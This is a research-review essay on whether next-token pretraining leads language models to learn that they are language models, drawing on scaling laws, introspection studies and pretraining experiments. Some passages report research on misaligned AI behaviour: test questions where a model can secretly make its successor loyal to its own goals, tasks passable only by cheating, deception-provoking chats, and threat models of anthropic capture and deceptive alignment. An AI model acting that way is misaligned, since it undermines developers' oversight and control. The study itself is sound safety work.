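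Their explanation compares training to packing a knapsack. The best network of a given size fills its capacity with whatever lowers the loss most per bit stored. Each biographical fact helped with only a tiny fraction of the tokens, so patterns in the web text were always a better use of the space. The theory implies a minimum frequency below which a network of size M will not learn a fact at all:

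$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here α is the rate at which the loss on web text falls with model size. In their experiments the exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. But size alone may not be enough. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from the same theory of discrete skills, and in that law parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

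Small models can also learn something rare and then forget it. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from their networks for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of the task at each appearance, but updates for the common tasks erased it before the next one. Wide networks kept what they learned and built on it. The researchers found the same pattern when they inserted new tasks into the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

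A falling loss does not show that a model is accumulating such knowledge either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models after further pretraining on new documents. In a one-billion-parameter model, the loss on those documents fell and then levelled off over 100 passes, while recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The models learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned people and places, and no model ever learned some of them.

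These results refute the idea that a positive average gain guarantees learning. They weaken the view of Hubinger and colleagues less than they might seem to, because self-knowledge could take up very little space. By the corrected scaling law, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 500 million more to lower its loss by 0.0002 nats. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that models store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter, so the extra parameters would hold about a billion bits. Even in the bottom row of the table, where the reduction in loss is a hundred times smaller, they would hold 10 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. A plain-text account of how developers built a corpus would be much shorter. Self-knowledge could therefore be worth storing in a large model even if its benefit were very small.

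This calculation assumes that a network stores the knowledge once and can then apply it wherever it is relevant. The biographies failed because each fact had to be worth storing on its own. Gu and colleagues showed this by discarding some of them. With a larger model and four times as many people, recall was near zero when they kept all the biographies or 62.5% of them, but rose to about 40% when they kept only 56% and repeated those more often.

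Self-knowledge would face the same threshold if a network had to learn each use of it separately. If the 2% of tokens in the example were divided evenly among 10,000 unrelated uses, each use would come up once in 500,000 tokens and lower the average loss by 0.00000002 nats. A network that could not infer these uses from the general fact that it is a trained model would then have a tiny incentive to learn each one as a separate habit, and hardly any incentive to learn the fact itself.

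## The view that it helps once models train on text written by models

Self-knowledge would reach that threshold more easily if it had one large use instead of thousands of small ones. Predicting text written by other language models may be such a use, because those models work more like the network being trained than any other author does. According to a 2026 LessWrong essay, a network benefits from modelling itself whenever it trains on a model-written passage, and the benefit grows as such passages become more common.

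### The argument from shared structure

The essay begins by arguing that to predict the next word well, a network has to infer what sort of document it is reading and what produced it, much as players of the online game GeoGuessr use small clues in a street photograph to work out where it was taken. People wrote most of the web, but networks also predict the output of Python interpreters and Unix shells quite well. The essay takes this as a sign that networks model whatever process produces a text, whether or not that process is a mind.

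Sometimes the process that produced a passage is another language model. To predict a person's writing, the network has to model a mind unlike its own, and it will often get the next word wrong anyway. It can predict a GPT model's writing more easily by relying on what it would write itself, which is probably similar because language models tend to converge on similar representations. The network can use this shortcut only where it recognises a passage as model-written. According to the essay, training therefore rewards a network for recognising such text and drawing on its own processing to predict it.

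Felix Binder, an alignment researcher and cognitive scientist, made much the same suggestion in a comment on his introspection experiments. If the training data of GPT N contains outputs of GPT N−1, the newer model could use its own default behaviour as a proxy for the older model's. He added that people seem to do this to some degree when they guess how others will act from how they would act themselves.

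If a model is predicting text written by a system that works in the same way, looking inward gives it evidence about that system. This answers an objection in the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms*, that introspection gives a model no clear advantage because the model is predicting the text of other systems. A commenter on the post replied instead that the web is full of people reporting their own thoughts, but conceded that learning to predict those reports is not training in introspection.

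This view also avoids Ricón's point about constants. The network is always a language model, but only some of the pages it reads were written by one, so the author's identity can carry information about the next token. The author's identity is a fact about the document, like the name of the recipe website in the first section, and an outsider who knew it could benefit too. Unlike the network, though, the outsider has no system similar to the author to consult. Self-knowledge would narrow the gap between the network and an ideal predictor without adding information about the text.

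### What the essay concedes

The model-written text comes from a network's predecessors, so any self-model the network builds is a model of those predecessors. The essay accepts this and describes the network as always chasing an afterimage.

The essay also accepts that such a self-model would have no special status. The network would build it from observed text, with the same machinery it uses for every other author, and the context could easily distort it. The essay gives the example of a player of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, who found that he could call for a helicopter in any story and one would arrive. The request made the text look like a war story, so a helicopter became likely. A few misleading sentences could change a network's picture of itself in the same way. The essay suggests that human self-models are harder to distort because people learn almost everything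 through their own eyes and bodies, and nobody can forge that viewpoint by talking to them.

The essay cites experiments as evidence that networks can introspect at all. In these experiments, researchers inject a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model what they injected. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models could sometimes answer correctly but called this ability highly unreliable. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, described a year of such results as "fairly messy".

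With these concessions, the essay's "self-awareness" is close to a good model of a character called GPT. A network could model this character accurately, and use that model to predict the relevant text, without representing that it is itself a system of the same kind. The main difficulty for this view is whether the incentive to model the character extends to representing that fact.

### Outputs that return as training data

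Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had reached a related conclusion from a theory of the brain called active inference. On this theory, an organism tries to keep the difference between its predictions and its sensory input small, either by revising the predictions or by acting on the world until the input matches them. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can give up the expectation or put on a coat.

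Pretraining resembles the revising half. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models also have a weak form of the acting half, because their outputs change the world that later corpora record. People publish model-written text on web pages, carry out plans that assistants gave them, feed outputs into other software and pick up ways of thinking from what they read. What models mostly lacked in 2023 was any perception of these effects. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what a model did after its release fed into the training of the next. The paper foresees three ways for the loop to close, from the loosest to the tightest:

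- Outputs appear on the web, data curation fails to remove them, and the next generation trains on them.
- Developers collect users' conversations with a model and fine-tune future versions of the same model on them.
- A model learns continuously, with its outputs and the users' replies directly updating its weights.

A loop is tighter when the delay is shorter, successive versions share more weights, and more of the training data comes from interaction. Kulveit and colleagues expect self-awareness to grow as the loop tightens, provided successive models are similar and capable enough to identify with one another.

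They illustrate this with a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which figure on the screens is him. Knowing something about his appearance, such as his hair colour, would help. Waving a hand would be highly effective, because he could look for the figure that waves. For a model, reading a description of language models is like learning one's hair colour, and producing an output that later comes back as input is like waving.

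The wave works because the man knows that he is waving and sees the result at once. Continuous learning could preserve some of this. The first route, the only one of the three that runs through ordinary pretraining, preserves very little, because a new network has no record of what its predecessor wrote to match against the returning text. That text gives it more evidence about models of its kind but hardly any about which of them it is.

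The loop also doesn't change what a single training run rewards. Another forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls pretraining "consequence-blind" because the data do not depend on the model's actions, and notes that this no longer holds once AI-generated text enters the corpus. But a model's outputs affect only the training data of later models. The older model gets no gradient signal from the new run, and the new model's own corpus is still fixed. Over several generations, ways of writing that spread on the web would become more common in training data, but this could happen without any model representing that it was happening.

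The post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* attributes the pressure to form self-models to post-training instead. People often need to model themselves to model what others think of them. For example, a chess player who has left a piece undefended, and sees that the opponent has not noticed, makes the next move quickly to avoid giving the mistake away. The post argues that post-training puts models in a similar position, because satisfying users requires anticipating what they expect of the model. If self-models come mostly from post-training, lower pretraining loss would not explain them.

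### How much model-written text would be needed

Neither the LessWrong essay nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate the share of model-written text in training data, though both arguments depend on it. Such text enters a corpus when developers scrape what people have published, or when developers generate it themselves, for example by having a model rewrite web pages as textbook exercises.

Curation affects these two sources differently. A filter against scraped model text removes the pages it can recognise. The remaining pages are harder for the network to recognise too, and it can't use the shortcut on a page that it mistakes for human writing. A large network may still recognise much that a small filter misses. Developers add synthetic text deliberately, so it doesn't have to get past such a filter, and it often comes from their own earlier models, which are the most similar to the new network.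 Synthetic text should therefore offer the strongest incentive of this kind.

Let f be the model-written share of the scraped text, r the fraction of it that the filter removes, d the fraction of the remainder that the network recognises, and s the saving in nats on each recognised token. If the filter removes nothing else, the average saving over the corpus is

$$\text{saving} = \frac{f(1-r)}{1-fr}\; d\, s$$

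If f is 20%, r and d are both one half, and s is 0.01 nats (all invented values), model-written text makes up 11% of the filtered corpus and the average saving is 0.00056 nats. This is nearly three times the figure in the first row of the earlier table, and by the same scaling law it is worth about 2% more training data. If developers instead made a fifth of the corpus synthetic, and the network recognised all of it, the saving would be 0.002 nats, or about 7.6% more data. So the incentive could be larger than the one Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, if s is as large as 0.01 nats.

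### Model-written text as one more style

The saving s should include only what self-knowledge adds to what the network has already learned from model-written text. The essay concludes that a model author is easier to predict than a human author, but this is the wrong comparison for measuring s. A network trained on billions of words by chatbots may predict them well because it has learned their style, just as it learns the style of legal contracts.

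A network also predicts a passage better simply by being similar to the model that wrote it. If the network's probabilities exactly matched the other model's, it would predict the passage as well as anything could, even if it represented nothing about itself or the other model.

Recognising that a model wrote a text helps a network only if it should predict that text differently from human text in the same context. One reason it might need to is temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a generating model favours its likeliest tokens. Suppose that the model writing the text (the author) and the model predicting it (the reader) both give three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the author's program squares these numbers and rescales them, so it picks the words with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A reader that keeps the original numbers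 has an average loss of 0.685 nats, and one that makes the same adjustment has a loss of 0.594. The adjustment lowers the loss by 0.091 nats because the reader's original probabilities match the author's, but the reader doesn't need to represent that similarity. It only needs to have learned to predict more confidently in text with this style.

Much of the model-written text on the web also comes from assistants, whose characteristic phrases and caution come largely from post-training. A network in pretraining has not been through that stage, so it can't predict these features from its own tendencies and has to learn them from examples, as it would learn a columnist's favourite expressions. The shortcut of predicting from its own tendencies works best for text from base models, and for mistakes caused by the network's design or the way it divides text into tokens.

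More model-written text also means more examples of the style, which leaves less for self-knowledge to explain on each token. Suppose, for a corpus of fixed size, that the loss remaining after the network has learned these habits shrinks with the amount of model-written text at the same rate as the data term in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The total left for self-knowledge to remove is then proportional to

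$$f \times f^{-0.366} = f^{0.634}$$

Here f is the share of model-written text in the corpus. A tenfold increase in f would multiply the total by about 4.3. So the essay may be right that the incentive grows with the share, but it would grow more slowly than a simple count of passages suggests.

One small experiment has looked for self-models of this kind. Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, had GPT-2-medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, write an article from each of 12 news headlines from September 2026. He then gave the first part of each article to a Qwen3 base model with four billion parameters to continue. Qwen's continuations shared more words with the rest of GPT-2's articles, which Qwen had not seen, than with the same part of the articles Qwen wrote from the headlines alone. In one case, the text given to Qwen described a study of children with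 ADHD and a control group but stopped before the result. Both GPT-2 and Qwen went on to write that the children with ADHD had done better.

The overlap is weak evidence, because any competent reader might have shown the same pattern. Qwen and GPT-2 were continuing the same passage, while the articles that Qwen wrote from the headlines could have gone in other directions by that point. In a second, more informative test, Chopra added the start of a date to finished articles. Qwen completed it with earlier years for GPT-2's articles than for its own, even after he removed articles that mentioned specific years. This suggests that Qwen can tell the two kinds of text apart. But Chopra describes what it learned as a style from an earlier era, as one would expect if the rival explanation were correct.

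### An observation that would separate the explanations

A network predicts text by similar models unusually well just because it resembles them, so that result doesn't show that knowing it is a model helps. A better test would keep the text the same and change only the network's evidence about who wrote it.

Researchers could train two networks, A and B, on the same corpus but with different tokenizers, so that the networks make different mistakes when counting the letters in words. The corpus would include documents stating that an invented system called Marlow uses A's tokenizer and that another, Tamsin, uses B's, but no text by either system. The researchers would then show both networks the same passage, in which a chatbot is about to give a letter count, once with the chatbot named Marlow and once with it named Tamsin. They would record how much probability each network gives to the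 mistakes typical of A and of B.

| Explanation | Effect of the name on network A | Effect of the name on network B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned style | None | None |
| General knowledge about tokenizers | More probability on A's mistakes for Marlow and on B's mistakes for Tamsin | The same as in A |
| Self-knowledge | More probability on A's mistakes for Marlow, little change for Tamsin | More probability on B's mistakes for Tamsin, little change for Marlow |

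Only a network that connected the description of a tokenizer with the way its own input is tokenized would have reason to rely on its first guess for one name and not the other. If neither network showed the pattern in the last row, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network might have learned all the facts it needed without combining them.

The existing experiments closest to this design compare a model with a near twin, but they test what models report about themselves rather than their loss on a corpus. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) made such a comparison and found no sign that a model had privileged access to its own workings. Binder reported that, before any special fine-tuning, all the models he tested except Llama were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour than that of other models.

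## The view that it arises as a by-product of text about AI

The first three views differ on whether self-knowledge lowers prediction loss. The fourth holds that self-knowledge can arise even if it doesn't. A network that learns how language models work will better predict the papers, code and news about them in its corpus, just as learning some anatomy helps it predict medical text. It then needs only a small further step to represent that it is itself a language model. If it doesn't take this step in pretraining, post-training will teach it to say what it is, and it can connect that statement with what it has learned about language models.

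Nobody in the debate doubts that networks learn about language models from their corpus, but it is doubtful that a network also learns that it is one itself. If learning this doesn't lower the loss, pretraining gives no gradient signal towards it, so something else has to explain why a network would learn it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a picture of the world may be simpler with this fact than without it, but that isn't obvious, since adding a "you are here" arrow to a street map doesn't make the map simpler. The suggestion is more plausible if the network has already learned some features of its own situation as separate habits, for instance that text always comes cut into the same tokens and breaks off at a certain length. The fact that it is a language model would then explain several habits at once.

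Even if the step happens only in post-training, the view can still explain how assistants come to know what they are. Next-token prediction would then have taught the network facts about language models, but not that those facts apply to it.

### A sentence addressed to its reader

In a footnote, Carlsmith invents a sentence to the effect that anyone predicting its next token is a language model at OpenAI, but also warns the model that Google might be training it instead. This example shows why more text cannot supply the whole connection.

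Suppose that network A is in training at OpenAI and network B at Google, and that both corpora include the footnote. An ideal reasoner that didn't know which of the two it was would update its odds by Bayes' rule, where s is the fact that its corpus contains the sentence:

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)}$$

Both corpora contain the sentence, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This would be true for any number of copies, as long as both networks received them.

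The sentence might still help a network work out that it is some kind of language model. Its opening condition picks out roughly the right readers, because a network in pretraining is always predicting the next token and a person reading the footnote usually isn't. But to check that condition, the network would have to represent what it is doing, which is most of what the sentence was supposed to teach it. Training doesn't reward the check either. The loss falls if the network gives a high probability to the words "language model" at that point in the footnote, and a network that represents Carlsmith as a philosopher addressing an imagined reader can do this as well as one that takes the sentence to be about itself.

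Text can help a network work out *which* model it is only where its corpus differs from those of other models. For example, a network that has read about events in 2025 could rule out being GPT-3. But a corpus describes earlier models and contains little or nothing about the one being trained. A company can write post-training data for one particular model, but even then an assistant may learn only part of its identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked which model it was, it typically replied that Google had trained it, but it never gave its model name and sometimes claimed not to have versions.

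### Memorised answers and real understanding

In a May 2023 podcast interview, which Ricón quotes on Nintil, Cotra compared self-knowledge with arithmetic. GPT-2 had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4, but it couldn't reliably carry tens or multiply three-digit numbers. Later models seemed to have learned rules, which they applied imperfectly. She guessed that the models of 2023 were still at the memorising stage of situational awareness. They knew they were supposed to call themselves machine-learning models, and they often gave the right training dates and company, but it wasn't clear that they could use this knowledge in new ways. She expected a deeper understanding to get models more reward in some cases, so training would reinforce it.

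Cotra also argued that a model is more likely to develop a deeper concept of itself the more situations require it to tell people exactly what it is, because it has to get all the answers right at once. Ricón didn't believe this. GPT-4 could already say that it was a language model, that OpenAI had made it and that it had access to plug-ins, and he thought teaching it such things did little.

Ricón also imagined an assistant called Chad that helps a user start a rocket company. Chad finds engineers to hire, does rough calculations and suggests factory sites, and once the rocket works it waits for the next prompt. Ricón argued that if a system this useful is possible without situational awareness, there is less reason for training to produce that awareness, and the system's developers may end the training run before it appears. Cotra agreed that such a system was possible in principle but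 didn't expect it by default, because developers keep giving models information about being models.

Ricón concluded that the two of them were mostly restating their starting assumptions. He hoped they might at least agree that a network that had only been pretrained would lack situational awareness. ChatGPT could say that it was some kind of GPT model, and the base version of GPT-4 would know even less. He therefore thought post-training was a more likely source of such awareness, though still not a very likely one.

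Whether Cotra's analogy holds depends on how many different questions a model has to answer. There are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers (900 × 900), so a network that learns to multiply avoids storing an enormous table. But a model's name, maker and training date fit in a short memorised list. Questions about what a model can do are more like arithmetic, because users keep inventing new ones. They may ask whether it can open a link, listen to a recording or remember yesterday's conversation, and a general understanding of language models would let it answer many of these.

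Post-training contains questions like these, but pretraining contains hardly any about the network being trained. The analogy therefore supports the idea that models learn what they are during post-training, but gives little reason to think they learn it earlier. Even in post-training, a model could answer such questions with only a good description of a character called the assistant.

Carlsmith took a position between the two. He found it very plausible that models would learn detailed general information about machine learning, and tended to think they would also learn self-locating information, though he was less sure of this. He didn't know how much pretraining data would tell a model about its own situation, or whether next-token prediction would give it any incentive to form a self-concept. But he was wary of dismissing a model's claim to be GPT-4 as mere memorisation. He argued that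 if the model uses the claim as coherently as someone who understood it would, we should assume by default that it has something like understanding. He also thought that confident claims that language models learn only shallow patterns had held up poorly.

He expected situational awareness mainly because of the work that people want AI systems to do. A robot butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and a software assistant that arranges meetings has to know the date. Neither reason applies to a network predicting a fixed corpus. Cotra thought that a laboratory mouse plausibly has a fairly stable sense of itself, but almost certainly no idea of what science is or why it is in an experiment. Since the mouse lacks this general knowledge, its sense of itself presumably comes from having a body and acting on its surroundings. A network in pretraining has the general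 knowledge, but it has no body and doesn't act on its surroundings.

### Removing and adding text about AI

If self-knowledge comes from text about AI, a network trained on less of that text should know less about itself. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues varied the amount of such text. They studied its effect on behaviour, not self-knowledge, but theirs is the most controlled experiment of this kind.

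Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. For one model, they used a keyword filter to remove text about AI. It removed any page with a term such as "OpenAI", "transformer" or "HAL 9000", and any page that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills" or "deceives". The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other pages. They designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it also flagged many pages that weren't about AI, and the true share of text about AI was probably smaller.

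For other models, they kept the ordinary text about AI and added synthetic documents, usually about 1% of the total. These included news articles, research papers and film summaries in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices for the base models.

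| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Text about AI removed, documents about well-behaved AIs added | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
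| Documents about well-behaved AIs in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Training text about AIs clearly has a large effect on what a model predicts an AI will do. But the test provides almost no evidence about what the model takes itself to be, because every prompt for the base models began by telling the model it was an artificial intelligence. The model then only has to predict what an AI of the kind described in its corpus would choose, just as it could predict a nurse's choice after the words "You are a nurse". Tice and colleagues similarly describe the test as a measure of how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" character will behave.

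In a side experiment, the researchers wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity named by a newly invented token, added them to the training text, and then told the model in the prompt that it was this entity. The model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary web text. Only the prompt connected it with the entity, so it didn't need any true knowledge of itself to behave this way. The evidence is modest because the researchers had also removed text about AI from this model's training data, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

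After post-training, the models were also asked the questions without first being told that they were AIs. On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time without the statement and 41.0% with it. For the model trained on additional documents about well-behaved AIs, the rates were 13.2% and 12.4%. Many of the questions mention things like "your developers" or "your successor model", which indicate that the model is an AI even without the statement. The small difference in the second model is therefore weak evidence that it already took itself to be an AI.

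There is better evidence that general knowledge about AI systems depends on text about AI. On a personality test that also addressed the models as AIs, the model trained with such text filtered out gave answers closer to chance. Tice and colleagues suggest that it poorly understood how an AI system should behave.

They measured capability by accuracy on benchmarks, not by prediction loss. After post-training, the average over seven benchmarks was 0.49 for the model trained on ordinary text and 0.48 for the one trained on filtered text. So a model can do about as well on general tasks without most of the text about AI, but such averages are far too coarse to show a reduction in loss of 0.0002 nats, the figure in the earlier example.

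The models are public, so researchers could compare their losses on pages unrelated to AI. They would have to account for the filtered model's training on only 453.5 billion different tokens of web text. This alone could raise its loss by up to 0.004 nats under the corrected Chinchilla formula, which is 20 times the assumed reduction from self-knowledge.

### The same documents in a larger pipeline

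OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

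On the questions from the earlier experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The pattern disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents, such as conversations chosen to provoke deception and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. In the chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither. In the agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

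In the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs didn't make the network behave worse, although they should have if it simply identified with the AIs it read about. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained with added documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action on 26.9% of the article questions, less often than the model trained on ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that documents about AIs, whether well or badly behaved, may make alignment more salient to a model.

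This doesn't show that the models lacked self-knowledge. A nurse who knows she is a nurse can read about negligent nurses without becoming negligent. The researchers also say that such documents may change behaviour by making a model better at recognising when it is being tested. That would be a form of situational awareness acquired from text about AI, as the by-product view predicts, but they did not measure it.

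### Corpora from before and after chatbots

The amount of text about chatbots in a corpus also depends on when it was collected. The Pile was collected before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, while Dolma is newer and includes them. In *Who Put the I in AI*, Kristina Šekrst gave small base models trained on each kind of corpus prompts about inner life, ranging from a plain question to a story about a chatbot. She counted how often the models continued in the first person as an AI.

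Pythia-410M, trained on the Pile, did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and she judged all 62 to be accidental. OLMo 2 1B, trained on the newer kind of corpus, did so more often, but 74% of the cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. For plain questions, the rate was 0.8%. The same model mentioned AIs in the third person in 29% of its continuations, so it had learned to write about chatbots but did not normally write as one.

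Šekrst found that the model described itself as an AI in some continuations by 147 billion tokens of pretraining, but did so no more often as pretraining continued to four trillion, although Šekrst had expected the newer corpus to teach this behavior. The share of such continuations rose from 1.8% to 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning on only about 0.65 billion tokens. In this stage of post-training, a model learns to imitate chosen answers.

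The number of examples doesn't explain the difference. By her figures, "as an AI language model" occurs about 730 times in Dolma and about 1,740 times in the fine-tuning data. But the phrase is nearly 10,000 times more frequent per token in the fine-tuning data, and there the assistant is describing itself, rather than a page quoting a chatbot.

This fits the version of the by-product view in which pretraining supplies the facts and post-training supplies the connection. But the evidence covers only models of about a billion parameters, which may be too small to learn a rare and difficult fact. The shift into the first person also doesn't prove that the model made the connection. Šekrst points out that a novelist who switches from "she" to "I" changes the narrator's position without becoming the character.

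### Models trained on old text

A more drastic way to remove text about AI is to train on text from before AI existed. In the discussion of Carlsmith's report, one reader proposed a similar safety measure, which was to train a powerful model on text that ends in 2000 and use post-training to teach it that it is human. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with a much earlier cut-off. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

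Apart from material included by mistake, this corpus contains nothing about digital computers, so the network could not have been trained on text about things like itself. In 1930, a computer was a person who did calculations. When a user asked talkie about the future of computers, in an exchange posted in a discussion headed *Talkie*, it described an office job with steady work, a comfortable income and hours from ten to six.

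Talkie also describes itself as a person. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Benjamin Breen asked the chat version "Who are you?" without giving it a persona, as a baseline for an experiment on altering single neurons. He reports that it normally answers with historical people and professions. In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, a user's chat shows it claiming to be an unmarried writer who was born in Virginia in 1856, went to Princeton and studied law. The birthplace, year, university and legal studies fit Woodrow Wilson, so the model may have pieced the answer together from biographies. However, the user had asked for "human terms", which invites such an answer.

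The by-product view predicts these answers for a network trained on no text about language models, but one complication is that some modern text may have leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered out pages that seemed too modern, yet the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its training data may therefore have included a little text about computers too. If so, this was not enough to change how it usually describes itself.

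The other complication is post-training, since the answers come from the chat version, not the base model. The researchers avoided ordinary chatbot data because it would have taught talkie modern ideas of what an assistant is. They started with question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Talkie still picked up modern habits, and an earlier version with seven billion parameters ended up speaking in lists like those in web articles. Talkie's descriptions of itself as human could therefore reflect the old books used in post-training as well as what it learned in pretraining.

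Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. They compared the two on language understanding, numeracy, general knowledge and programming. Talkie did worse on average, partly because its corpus is full of scanning errors. In their tests, a model trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. But when the prompt contained examples of Python code, talkie could write some very simple programs. For example, it turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. So it can sometimes use ideas missing from its corpus if the prompt supplies them.

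Asking the base versions of both models what they are would remove the effect of post-training, but the answers would still be hard to interpret. If talkie answered as a person, that would not show that the missing text about AI had made a difference, because Pythia also answered as people, even though its corpus included modern research papers. If the modern twin answered as an AI, it might only be continuing the kind of chatbot transcript now common on the web.

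## Whether a predictor must locate itself or only the text in front of it

To predict the next word of a weather report from 1987, a language model has to work out where and when the reporter was writing. It isn't obvious that the model's own position also matters. The best reason to think it might comes from an idealised theory of prediction, in which every hypothesis that describes a world must also specify where in that world the data come from.

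### Location in the idealised case

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that no real computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and favours short ones, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. The total weight behind data that begin with the string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

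where U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. The prediction for the next symbol comes from comparing the weights of the programs that continue x in each possible way.

Some of these programs only encode regularities, such as that "u" usually follows "q". Others compute a whole world from simple laws and then print what one part of it contains. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a lawful world may need very few bits. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. But laws alone don't produce a stream of data. The program must also say where to read the data and how to turn them into symbols:

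$$\ell(p) \approx \ell(\text{laws and starting state}) + \ell(\text{where and how to read})$$

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew attention to the second term in a 2016 essay on the universal prior, the weighting described above. If the data come from a camera, the program in every such hypothesis has to specify the camera's location, first picking out the Earth from among the planets and then the camera from everything on Earth. If there were 10²⁴ possible places, all with addresses of equal length, specifying one would take about 80 bits.

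However, the program locates the stream of data, not the predictor. For an animal the two are nearly the same, because its data arrive through its own eyes and ears. But a language model's text can be located without locating the model. One program might describe the stream as the web pages that passed certain filters, and another as the text that a certain server feeds to a certain network. Both pick out the same text, so however much of it the model read, only the programs' lengths could favour one over the other.

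In a program that simulates the whole world, pointing at the server might even be the shorter way to locate the text, since the simulation already includes the filtering. A real network can't simulate the world and look up a file in it, so it has to predict pages from what it knows about writers, websites and perhaps filters. None of that requires the network to locate itself.

### The camera behind a corpus

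Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean whatever turns the world into a predictor's data. They borrow the term from an earlier thought experiment about a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could put a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens and take the real one, and a system trained to predict the camera's picture would then correctly predict a picture of a diamond. Such a predictor needs to model both the world and the camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead to web pages, which are then scraped, filtered and turned into tokens.

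A network could model how its data is collected in two ways. It could model one particular physical process, such as a company collecting web pages, with uncertainty only about the details. Or it could be what Hubinger and colleagues call a general inductor, whose model covers every data stream in the world that might be its input. They think the general version is probably simpler, because it doesn't need a built-in rule about which data streams count.

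The general version worries Hubinger and colleagues because some of the possible streams are simulated. A powerful future AI might run many copies of the predictor's situation, feed them realistic text and at some point change it. A predictor that gave this possibility enough weight could start to predict what the people or machines running the simulation would do next. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture", after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's existing in a certain place (the term is unrelated to the company Anthropic). *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a similar danger in the idealised case, where some of the simulated worlds contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the predictions. Those agents would have to guess which part of their world the program prints, because nothing inside that world would show them.

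Until someone interferes, the simulated stream and the real one contain the same text. The text therefore doesn't change the odds that the stream is simulated rather than real, and believing the right hypothesis doesn't lower prediction loss.

### Pfau's charge and the reply

Jacob Pfau thought this worry was inconsistent with the claim that situational awareness is minimally relevant to pretraining. If a network is likely to reason about whether its data come from a simulation, it must already be reasoning about its own situation. It is hard to see why a network would develop that reasoning if it does little to improve prediction.

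The reply on the post by Hubinger and colleagues said that situational awareness matters less in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, and that when a model comes to understand its training process matters a lot for deceptive alignment. This defends the word "minimally" but doesn't explain why the worry about simulations is compatible with it.

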